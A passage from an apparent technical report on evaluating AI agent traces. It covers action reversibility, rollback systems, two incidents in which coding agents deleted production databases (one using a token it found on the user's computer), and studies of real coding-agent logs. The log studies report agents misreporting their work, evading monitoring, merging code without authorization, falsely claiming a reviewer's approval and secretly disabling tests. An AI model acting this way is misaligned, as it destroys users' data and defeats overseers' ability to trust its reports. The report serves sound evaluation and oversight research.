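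The classes are not yet standard, so two analysts could read the same trace and report very different shares of irreversible actions. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

### Reversibility depends on context

The same tool call can be easy to undo in one situation and impossible to undo in another, so an action can't be classified as reversible by the tool's name alone.

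| Action | Easier to undo | Harder to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | A working backup exists | The file was the only copy |
| Sending an email | The message is still waiting to go out | The recipient has read it |
| Issuing a refund | The payment is pending | The money has reached the customer |

In step 5 of the refund run, the agent issued the $80 refund, and the log then recorded the state as "refund pending". If the payment service lets the company cancel a pending refund, the step was reversible at that point. After the payout, it is compensable at best, since the company has to ask for the money back. If an impostor has taken the money and disappeared, the step is irreversible in practice.

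Step 8 made a reversal slightly harder, because the company would also have had to correct its message that the refund was on its way. A useful log would record the refund's status and the deadline for cancelling it.

### What can an analyst compute from a trace?

The table applies five possible measures to the refund run, which made seven calls with five different tools.

| Measure | Refund run | Status |
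|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions as a share of all tool calls | 0 of 7 while the refund is pending, 1 of 7 if the money is lost | Anthropic has estimated it for real use, but there is no agreed definition |
| Share of risky changes preceded by a check, backup or approval | 0 of 1 | Proposal |
| Changes since the last restorable point | Unknown, because the log lists no backups | Proposal, based on an established measure of time |
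| Time and cost to restore | Unknown until someone tries | Established in ordinary computer operations |
| Reversibility ratio: share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible | 4 of 5, if a refund is compensable | Proposal by Zhai and colleagues |

The second measure resembles the one in *Near-Miss*, which counts changes made without a required lookup. In Anthropic's usage data, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are only indirect evidence for the second measure because they don't show how many of the irreversible calls had protection.

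Companies already set targets for the third and fourth measures when they plan for disasters. A recovery point objective is the longest period of recent data they are willing to lose, and a recovery time objective is the longest they are willing to wait for a restore. The cloud host Railway offers MySQL backups whose newest restorable point is about a minute old, whereas a nightly backup can be almost a day old. An agent can make hundreds of changes in that time, so it is useful to count the changes as well as the hours. The trace records the changes, but the time of the last backup usually has to come from another system.

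The reversibility ratio describes the tools an agent could use, so an analyst can calculate it before the run starts. It doesn't depend on what the agent did. With the refund agent's tools, the ratio would be 0.8 whether the agent only looked up orders or issued ten refunds.

Zhai and colleagues infer that a path of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions that are hard or impossible to undo. For seven steps at a ratio of 0.8, that is at least 1.4 actions. The inference holds only if agents use the hard-to-undo tools at least in proportion to their share of the toolset. Many agents read far more than they write, so an analyst with a trace should count the actual calls.

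### Returning to a checkpoint with AgentRewind

Checkpoint systems save the agent's memory and its environment together, so that both can return to the same moment. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, present one for agents that work on files:

1. The software logs every model call and tool call, and saves the state of the working folder around each one.
2. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it requests a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
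3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
4. The software restores the files and the agent's memory to that checkpoint, then adds the note to the memory.
5. The agent continues from there. The software reads the results of earlier steps from the log and doesn't run them again, so any outside effects happen only once.

In one test, an agent had to repair a library for astronomy files and catalog a set of images, while leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent without rewind tried to recreate them, but the contents didn't match, and it met nine of the ten requirements. Under another strategy, the agent restarted from the beginning 26 times and met eight. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalog program.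 It kept its repairs to the library, got the six files back and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues compared four strategies on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks, and three of them on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart from the beginning with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
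| Continue, with a safety model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

In another test, the agent continued each of 50 failed runs both with and without rewind. It recovered in 30% of cases with rewind and 8% without.

In tests that removed one part of the system at a time, restoring the agent's memory but not its files gave 43.9% success on MettleBench, well below the 62.2% for agents that never rewound. Such an agent has forgotten changes that are still in its files. Restoring the files but not the memory gave 65.9%, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2%. A company that cuts back the conversation after an error without restoring the files may therefore make matters worse.

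The gains would probably be smaller in production. After each failed submission, a checking program gave the agent the first requirement it had not met, and most real tasks have no such checker. Without one, the agent has to notice the problem itself, and failed runs often reach lock-in before the agent notices. MettleBench also includes many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as rewriting a project's history, which favors a system that can undo them. On Terminal-Bench, the advantage over continuing was only 4.4 percentage points. The poor results for safety review come from one small model that blocked actions whenever its reply was unreadable, so they are weak evidence about better reviewers.

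### Deciding when to go back, and how far

Rollback-Induced Reflection, the system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), uses further calls to the agent's language model to make three decisions, rather than relying on the agent alone to notice that it is stuck.

The first is when to go back. A reviewer reads the run if the agent asks for a rollback, and otherwise every four to eight steps. After each review it gives an urgency between 0 and 1, which sets the wait until the next one:

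steps until next review = 4 + (1 − urgency) × 4

An urgency of 0.75 leads to another review after five steps. The reviewer can also refuse a request. If an action failed only because the agent skipped some preparation, the agent can do the preparation and carry on.

The second decision is where to resume. The system finds a stretch of the run that probably contains the cause, then chooses the latest checkpoint in it that is free of the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

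The third is what the agent should remember. Suppose an agent in a simulated house finds a key in a drawer and picks it up, and a rollback then returns the key to the drawer. The system keeps the route to the key as a record of an earlier attempt, but tries to remove any claim that the agent is holding the key.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general research questions. The table shows average success across the three.

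| Model | Best other method | Rollback-Induced Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.8% | 76.5% |

Rollback and notes worked much better together than either did alone. In the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time with no recovery system, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. The agents rolled back about once per task.

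These results seem to conflict with the simulation by Shen and colleagues, in which restarting at the step a judge had marked as the first mistake lowered the success rate. But Yu and colleagues' system looks for a state without the obstacle, which may not be just before the first mistake, and gives the agent notes on the failed attempt. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the difference in results.

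A rollback can also be useful when the agent has made no mistake but the user has changed their mind. Zhai and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event. Their software returned to just before the first hard-to-undo action that conflicted with the new request. An LLM judge scored the results of this partial rollback at 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything possible and starting again, a difference that could be due to chance. The partial rollback discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps, compared with 11.4 for the full restart.

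### What rollback systems cannot reach

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It doesn't undo network requests, changes in other companies' services or changes to the state of other running programs. Even inside the folder, it doesn't restore most file permissions or, if the folder is a version-controlled project, the project's recorded history.

Rollback-Induced Reflection has a similar limit. Yu and colleagues state that restoring a checkpoint can't retract a sent email. In the household and science simulations, their software sometimes restored a checkpoint by resetting the simulation and repeating the earlier actions. Repeating actions is harmless in a simulation, but on a live payment system it could issue the same refund twice.

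Neither system would recover the $80. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner wouldn't help either, because the tools are the limit. They suggest adding ways to undo or compensate for actions, and leaving irreversible steps until late in a task. *Task-State Governance* (2026) covers agents that operate ordinary apps. Before a rollback, its software shows the user which steps it can restore and which effects it can't reverse automatically, so that the user doesn't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

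### Two deleted production databases

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The engineer responsible describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026), and Fortune (2026) also covered it.

Grigorev was using the agent to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file listing what exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create duplicates. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file over. The agent unpacked the file and replaced the current one with it, so Terraform's list now included the course platform. The agent then said that deleting the resources through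 Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and ran the command at about 11 pm.

The session showed the agent's stated reason and the command, and Grigorev let the agent proceed because both looked sensible. He had not noticed that the agent had earlier replaced the file. Because of that replacement, the command deleted two and a half years of coursework instead of cleaning up duplicates. For a reviewer to see the difference, a log would need to list the resources a command is about to delete.

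The loss looked permanent at first because the command had also deleted the automatic backups. AWS's event list still showed a backup from 2 am, but Grigorev couldn't open it. AWS support found a copy that was invisible from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Faster support added about 10% to his cloud bill. A 2 am backup would have been missing up to 21 hours of changes, though Grigorev reports that all the homework was there.

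He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night his software restores one and runs a query on it. He also reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

The second case involved PocketOS, a company whose database was on Railway. While working on an unrelated problem, an agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, 2026, and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. Railway's own account is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

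The published request shows the action and the volume's identifier, but does not mark the volume as a production database. The token was valid for the whole account, so Railway's software accepted the request. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The route the agent used had no such delay, and it made the customer's backups look unavailable.

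PocketOS's founder first heard that the data was unrecoverable, according to Tom's Hardware, but Railway later restored it, apparently in full. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up their own. It has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions by software, and it now also delays deleting backups.

In both incidents, the loss was reversible because a copy survived that neither the customer nor the agent could reach. The customers had no way of knowing this at the time. An analyst counting how many risky actions had a backup should ignore any backup that the same command can delete.

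Other customers can't rely on such a copy. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. According to the reply, the two cases were "very different" because PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume, which Railway has safeguards for. In another thread, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a user reported that an agent had connected a new program to the production database and overwritten the data. The user had no backup, and Railway's first, automated reply was that Railway doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions like this".

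## What do logs from real use show?

The two database deletions are examples of what can go wrong in production. Large collections of logs from deployed coding agents give a better idea of how often failures happen. Users often have to correct these agents, but most of the failures in the logs waste time rather than destroy data. Researchers know much less about agents that do other work.

### Finding failures through users' complaints

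*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 public repositories. Developers had exported 14,789 of the sessions with SpecStory and published them alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from an early version of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding logs. The agent ran in a code editor in about 12,200 sessions and from a terminal in the other 8,300.

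The study looks for breakdowns that made the developer object. GPT-5.4 read the logs in three passes:

1. It listed episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or evidently meant. An episode counted only if the developer then corrected the agent or complained, and the model had to quote the messages that showed this.
2. It checked each episode against its quotations and kept 16,118 of 29,896.
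3. It labeled the remaining episodes by type, cause, damage and resolution.

The second pass removed many false alarms. In 36% of the rejected episodes, the first pass had flagged the agent for not doing something that it may have done in a tool call missing from the chat log.

Two experts reviewed 200 of the accepted episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. To check for missed episodes, annotators read 30 whole sessions and rated the completeness of the model's lists at 1.77 out of 2 on average. The model's labels matched the experts' 82% of the time on average, but only 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

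The table shows the types of episode. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to |
| Misread what the developer meant | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
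| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Called a feature complete that failed when the developer used it |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.56% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Used the syntax of a different command line |

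These percentages are shares of complaints, so the 38% figure doesn't mean that agents broke 38% of their constraints. The study doesn't report how often agents broke constraints, because it doesn't count the ones they obeyed.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, and nine of those affected the wider project or an outside system. In one, a developer wanted users to log in without a password, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the store of user accounts. The developer reported that this had destroyed user data, and a later change would have deleted the store again. In another, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

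The 0.07% figure is rough because the model and the experts agreed less on severity than on any other label. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. This is good evidence that such damage is uncommon among complaints, but the rate could still be many times higher than 0.07%.

Only 9.33% of episodes had a log that showed how the problem ended. In 91.49% of those episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

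The study includes an episode only if the developer objects, so it leaves out most errors that an agent fixed before anyone complained. Its results therefore don't show that agents almost never correct themselves. Duan and colleagues counted every error in their computer-use tests and found that agents corrected more than half.

Terminal sessions had 5.1 episodes per 100 user messages, compared with 13.2 in editor sessions. Broken constraints made up 49% of episodes in terminals and 32% in editors, while faulty code made up 8% in terminals and 23% in editors. When an episode caused damage, the damage reached an outside system in 7.8% of terminal cases and 1.6% of editor cases. Part of that difference is probably because agents in terminals more often deploy software or call outside services. Terminal and editor sessions also involved different agents and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show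 that moving an agent from an editor to a terminal would change its behavior.

Problems also tended to recur. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same repository also had one in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. This could be because faults went unfixed, or because some developers complain more than others.

### Are coding agents improving in real use?

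Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 user messages fell by about 0.8 each month on the fitted trend. Over the same period, broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of all episodes, while the shares for faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested extra work fell.

Broken constraints can make up a growing share of the total even while they become less frequent, as in the invented figures below.

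| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All episodes | 150 | 80 |
| Broken constraints | 45 | 32 |
| Broken constraints as a share of episodes | 30% | 40% |

Broken constraints fell by 29% in this example, but other problems fell faster. The later month had only 80 episodes, so the number of broken constraints would have risen only if their share had exceeded 56%. The shift in shares still shows developers which problems are proving harder to fix. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests, while obedience to a user's constraints and honest reporting are harder to measure and so harder to reward.

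Part of the overall fall may come from a change in the mix of sessions. Terminal sessions became more common in the later months, and they had less than half as many episodes per message. The average would therefore have fallen even if agents had not improved in either setting.

The same change affects the trend in self-reports, which made up 27% of episodes in terminals and 20% in editors. Their share rose in both settings, but neither rise was statistically significant on its own. The rise in the share of broken constraints is better supported because it was significant in both settings.

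Users may also be giving agents more demanding work. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic compared users' tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task rose about 25%. If more valuable tasks are also harder, agents have improved more than the fall in complaints suggests.

### Comparing SWE-chat, TraceLab and AgentLogs

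Three public collections let researchers study real coding sessions. SWE-chat gets its logs from developers who install a tool called Entire and publish the tool's records with their code. TraceLab, the source of the cost figures in the section on efficiency, holds logs from its creators' daily work. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects logs that GitHub displays publicly for agents running on GitHub's servers.

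| | SWE-chat | TraceLab | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories | 4,265 sessions from 43 developers | 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories |
| Records | Prompts, replies, tool calls, tokens, and who wrote each line of the saved code | Times, tokens, tool names and the length of each text | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and their results, tokens, and links to the proposed code changes |
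| Removes or lacks | Personal data, passwords, images and most abandoned sessions | The text of all prompts, tool inputs and tool results | User profiles, the history of saved code, and sessions on developers' own computers |
| Over-represents | Early users of Entire, whose own repository supplies 16% of sessions; Claude Code, with 69% | Researchers who build computer systems | Popular public projects; GitHub's Copilot agent, with 98.8% of recorded runs |

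The collections also define a session differently. In SWE-chat it is a whole conversation, while in AgentLogs it is the agent's response to one request. AgentLogs sessions are therefore more comparable to SWE-chat's user prompts, and there are 2.8 times as many of them. Comparing sessions with sessions makes AgentLogs look 35 times as large.

AgentLogs is the best of the three for studying failure, because GitHub displays a session whether or not it succeeded. SWE-chat usually misses sessions in which the developer gave up and saved nothing. An LLM judge gave the SWE-chat sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the true total and each scored zero.

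A large collection of logs can still mislead. Of the 54,299 AgentLogs sessions between November 24 and December 8, 2025, 35,080 were code review requests, which are rare in the rest of the data. Richards and colleagues infer that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions, so a simple count of sessions would show a surge in use that didn't happen.

The findings on cost, interruptions and surviving code come mainly from SWE-chat. The paper that introduces AgentLogs reports no results on these subjects, though the token counts in AgentLogs could be used to study cost.

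#### How much of the code survives?

About 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote in SWE-chat ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. Users deleted about 30%, and the agent or the user rewrote most of the rest. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions by hand to check whether the deleted code returned in another form, and in 92 of them it did not reappear at all.

The figure was 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of repositories also more than tripled between the releases, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The 44.3% figure and the later one are probably both too high, because the data leaves out work that developers abandoned entirely.

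Survival is also a poor measure of quality. When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call "vibe coding", 65.0% of the agents' lines survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents shared the writing. But an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. Users who accept more of an agent's code may be checking less of it.

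#### What does the code cost?

Vibe coding cost a median of $2.71 in model charges per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 for shared work. The line counts include code a person wrote, but the charges leave out that person's time, which makes shared work look cheaper. The figures cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to a commit.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of cost. In TraceLab, Zhu and colleagues found that agents spent 92.3% of total session time waiting for the user, often because someone had left a session open for hours or days. Analysts have to remove these gaps before comparing agents' speed.

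#### How often do users interrupt?

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. They objected to the result after another 45.7% of turns, according to an LLM judge that looked for corrections, rejections and reports of failure. Tracking only interruptions would miss most of this dissatisfaction.

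Users often interrupt just after the agent has finished planning. Claude Code has a tool for presenting a finished plan before it writes code. This tool accounts for 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Many users evidently stop the agent at that point to change the plan, when a change wastes little work.

SWE-chat reports that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's own data, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. The two datasets cover different users and may use different definitions. SWE-chat's example of a clarification uses Claude Code's built-in question tool, so its count may leave out questions that the agent asked in an ordinary message.

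### What companies see in their own logs

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published analysis of agent logs. It covers 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million users, sampled from US traffic in the first week of June 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers collected no prompts, code, tool inputs or model replies, but they could see the order, length and success of each call.

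About 9% of turns were long loops with repeated tool failures. These turns had a median of 36 model calls, compared with nine for the next longest type. Liu and colleagues conclude that tool failures can multiply the computing needed by up to four. The failures probably cause some of the extra work, but a turn with dozens of tool calls also has more chances to include a failure. Some of the loops may have been productive, but nobody can separate useful retries from wasted ones without the text of the calls.

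A few long sessions also used many of the tokens. In 7.8% of sessions, the software had to shorten the agent's history at least once to save space, and these used 44.2% of all tokens. The median Copilot session lasted only 4.2 minutes, so a company looking for savings would learn more from a sample of its longest sessions than from typical ones.

Anthropic's usage study is the main source for how many agent actions are irreversible. It estimates the share at 0.8% of tool calls, but an agent can make many calls in one run. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about 30% of runs with 45 calls would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain agents, such as those that email customers, but Anthropic couldn't check this because it has no reliable way to group its customers' calls into runs.

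Anthropic's 0.8% and the 0.07% in Tang and colleagues' study of developers' complaints measure different things. Anthropic counted actions that nobody could undo, including correct emails, while Tang and colleagues counted complaints in which the agent had done damage that was hard to repair.

Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the Claude model that labeled the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, so they are still supervising. But an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, which may be too late if the action is irreversible.

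### Is there evidence from outside coding?

Little of the evidence comes from outside coding. All three public collections and the Copilot logs cover coding agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, while fields such as customer service, sales and finance each made up a few percent at most. No comparable public collection covers real runs by refund agents, so the rates of corrupt success measured on tau-bench cannot be checked against production data.

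The broadest evidence comes from asking developers what they built. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems in production or a pilot. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common of 26 fields.

Most of these agents were simple and closely supervised:

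- 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.
- 70% used existing models with written instructions and no further training.
- 92.5% served people directly, and more than half of all the systems served the company's own employees.
- 66% could take minutes or longer to respond.

Several interviewed teams released their agents to employees first, because mistakes do less harm inside the company and colleagues can catch them. Another team had to keep older models running alongside new ones, because an upgrade could break a working agent.

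Human review was the main evaluation method for 74% of the deployed agents, supplemented by LLM judges and other methods. Three quarters of the teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users. They found suitable benchmarks scarce and hard to build. For such companies, traces are mainly for people to read, and automatic scores can at best help choose which ones to read.

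The typical agent in this survey is very different from those in the coding logs. Sessions in AgentLogs averaged 45.6 tool calls. Many of the problems that arise in long coding runs may be rare in a system that stops for human intervention after ten steps, though it could still skip an identity check in a single wrong step.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They also selected systems that had reached users, so the study contains little about projects that failed earlier. Developers described how they believe their agents work, and nobody checked their answers against logs. Agents have changed a lot since the survey closed, and the ten-step limit in particular may be out of date.

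### What real logs leave out

The public coding logs contain almost nothing from private projects. Agents might do worse on a company's old, undocumented software than on popular public code, or better on well-organized internal tools. Developers who publish their sessions are also likely to be unusually interested in agents and may be better than most at using them.

Logs also miss problems that users solve silently. A developer who sees a small mistake may correct it in the editor without telling the agent, or close the session and start again. Some types of failure go unreported more often than others. Suppose agents break 100 constraints and make 100 coding errors, and developers complain about 80 of the broken constraints but only 40 of the coding errors. A study of complaints would count twice as many broken constraints as coding errors, although the two were equally common. Tang and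 colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their finding that broken constraints are the most common problem may partly reflect which problems annoy developers enough to complain.

Errors that nobody noticed are the hardest to count, but Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* can find some of them because its LLM judges look for misconduct whether or not the user objected. The study covered 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. About 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success, and about 2% a severe attempt to evade monitoring. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One reasoned that it should not disable a project's tests, then disabled them without telling the user.

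The 2% is much lower than the 22.58% for inaccurate self-reports, but it is a share of all sessions and includes only severe cases, while the 22.58% is a share of complaints. A judge also can't recognize a false report unless the log contains evidence against it. If an agent uses a slightly wrong formula but truthfully reports that the tests passed, and the developer accepts the work, both methods will count the session as a success.

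## How should the measures be combined and acted on?

A company that judges its agents' paths soon has separate scores for outcomes, rule-following, honesty, effort and so on. It needs to combine them into a single number only to rank agents or to decide automatically whether a run was acceptable. Three of the methods described earlier do this with different formulas, and the choice of formula can change which run scores higher.

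### Three ways to combine scores

*AgentLens* takes a plain average of its six scores:

quality index = sum of the scores / number of scores

AgentPex, the tool by Sharma and colleagues, gives each score a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (important) or 1 (low priority). It then caps the weighted average at the lowest critical score:

aggregate score = the lower of (weighted average of all scores) and (lowest critical score)

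In Procedure-Aware Evaluation, Cao and colleagues count the outcome and each of their six checks as 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and multiply them. A single failure therefore cancels the success:

gated success = outcome × check 1 × check 2 × … × check 6

The table applies all three formulas to the same invented scores for three refund runs. The outcome and the rules are critical, true statements are important, and efficiency and tone have low priority. For the multiplication, the first three scores must be perfect and the other two don't count.

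| | Paid before the identity check | Slow and curt | Gave a refund date one day off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules obeyed | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| True statements | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Efficiency | 75 | 60 | 100 |
| Tone | 100 | 35 | 100 |
| **Plain average** | 79 | 79 | 96 |
| **Capped weighted average** | 20 | 89.5 | 96 |
| **Multiplication** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The plain average gives the same score to a run with a serious breach and a run with bad manners, because a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. Both the cap and multiplication separate these two runs, but multiplication penalizes a slightly wrong date as heavily as an early payment.

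An average can also hide differences between agents. In *AgentLens*, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash had almost the same quality index (64.1 and 64.8). The written reviews show that Pro was better at pausing for approval and staying within the permitted files, while Flash finished more of the work. A company that depends on approvals would probably prefer Pro, despite its slightly lower index.

Only measures marked as critical can trigger the cap. AgentPex always treats its rules about messages and its predicted plan as critical, but it treats rules about the order of steps, such as verifying identity before changing an account, as only important. Skipping an identity check may therefore lower the average without triggering the cap, unless the predicted plan also includes the check. In the airline run that scored 85, the four subjective or overly polite remarks triggered the cap.

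Multiplying the checks' scores compounds a judge's mistakes. If each of six checks wrongly fails 2% of clean runs, and the mistakes are independent, about 11% of clean runs will score zero.

### Double penalties and severity

One mistake can lower several scores. Sharma and colleagues give the example of the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A language model that extracts rules from a prompt may list this rule twice, once under the order of steps and once under message format, so one violation counts twice. An error can also cause others. If an agent invents an order number, the tool call has an invalid argument, the path departs from the plan, and the final state is wrong.

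In the refund example, suppose the company adds a sixth score for following the expected plan, and the run that paid too early gets 20 for that too. Its plain average falls from 79 to 69, although the agent did nothing else wrong. The other two results stay at 20 and 0, because a minimum or a product doesn't count the same failure twice. Sharma and colleagues suggest removing duplicate rules before scoring, and grouping violations that have the same cause.

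Multiplication also ignores how serious a violation is. Cao and colleagues propose adding weights based on operational risk to their method. Such weights are hard to choose. Under the point system in the *AgentLens* prompt, seven minor faults count as much as one serious fault. That may be reasonable for untidy code, but paying an impostor is worse than making seven chatty remarks.

A sensible compromise is to score a short list of serious rules as pass or fail and report the other measures separately. The company still has to decide which rules belong on the list, but it doesn't have to decide how much a good score on something like politeness should offset a serious violation, such as a skipped identity check.

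### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 traces a day, and 100 of them (1%) contain a serious violation. Its detector catches 90 of the violations (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 traces (5%). Only 15% of the 585 alerts are real, although the detector classifies about 95% of all traces correctly.

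The table compares three ways to improve this, again with invented rates.

| Method | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| A second check on every alert, which confirms 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones | 81 | 50 | 62% | 19 |
| A narrower rule, which catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of other traces | 60 | 50 | 55% | 40 |
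| The original detector, used only on 1,000 traces with refunds, which contain 80 of the violations | 72 | 46 | 61% | 28 |

The second check can be slow and expensive because it reads only 585 traces. But it has to make different mistakes from the detector. If it used the same model and criteria, it might confirm half of the false alarms, and then only 25% of the remaining alerts would be real.

In the last row, the same detector runs only on refund traces, with the same error rates. A larger share of its flags are correct because 8% of refund traces contain a violation, compared with 1% of all traces. However, it misses every violation in the other 9,000 traces.

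The time people need to read alerts is a tighter limit than the cost of computing. AgentPex cost about 1.9 cents per trace in its benchmark tests, so checking 10,000 traces a day would cost about $190. Reading 585 alerts at 20 minutes each would take 195 hours a day, which the second check would cut to 44. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who receive too many alerts will start to ignore them. They recommend sorting alerts by severity, merging duplicates from different traces and showing trends, but they did not test these remedies.

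### How many traces does someone have to read?

If a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen traces and finds no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance that all 3,000 traces would be clean is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. When no violations are found, dividing 3 by the number of traces read approximates this upper limit.

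For a company with 10,000 traces a day, a 0.1% violation rate means ten violations a day. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take 30,000 clean traces. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every violation. If the reviewer misses half of them, the upper limit on the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Analysts can use a random sample of traces to estimate how often a problem occurs, but this is a slow way to find examples. They can find examples faster by targeting, for example, traces with refunds, errors, complaints or unusually long paths. The share of violations in a targeted sample is not the rate for all traces, because analysts chose those traces expecting trouble.

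A company can do both by sampling at random within groups. Suppose it reads 300 of 1,000 refund traces and finds 12 violations, then reads 300 of the other 9,000 traces and finds 3. The estimated totals are 40 violations among the refunds and 90 among the rest, or 1.3% of all traces. Dividing the 15 violations by the 600 traces read would give 2.5%, which is too high because refunds make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the traffic.

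### Does it pay to stop a run early?

A company could also act on a trace while the agent is still working. The lock-in monitor described earlier gave little or no warning, and the largest test of early stopping suggests that restarting unpromising runs usually wastes effort. That test, reported in *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 147,002 recorded benchmark runs by coding agents in four combinations of model and scaffold.

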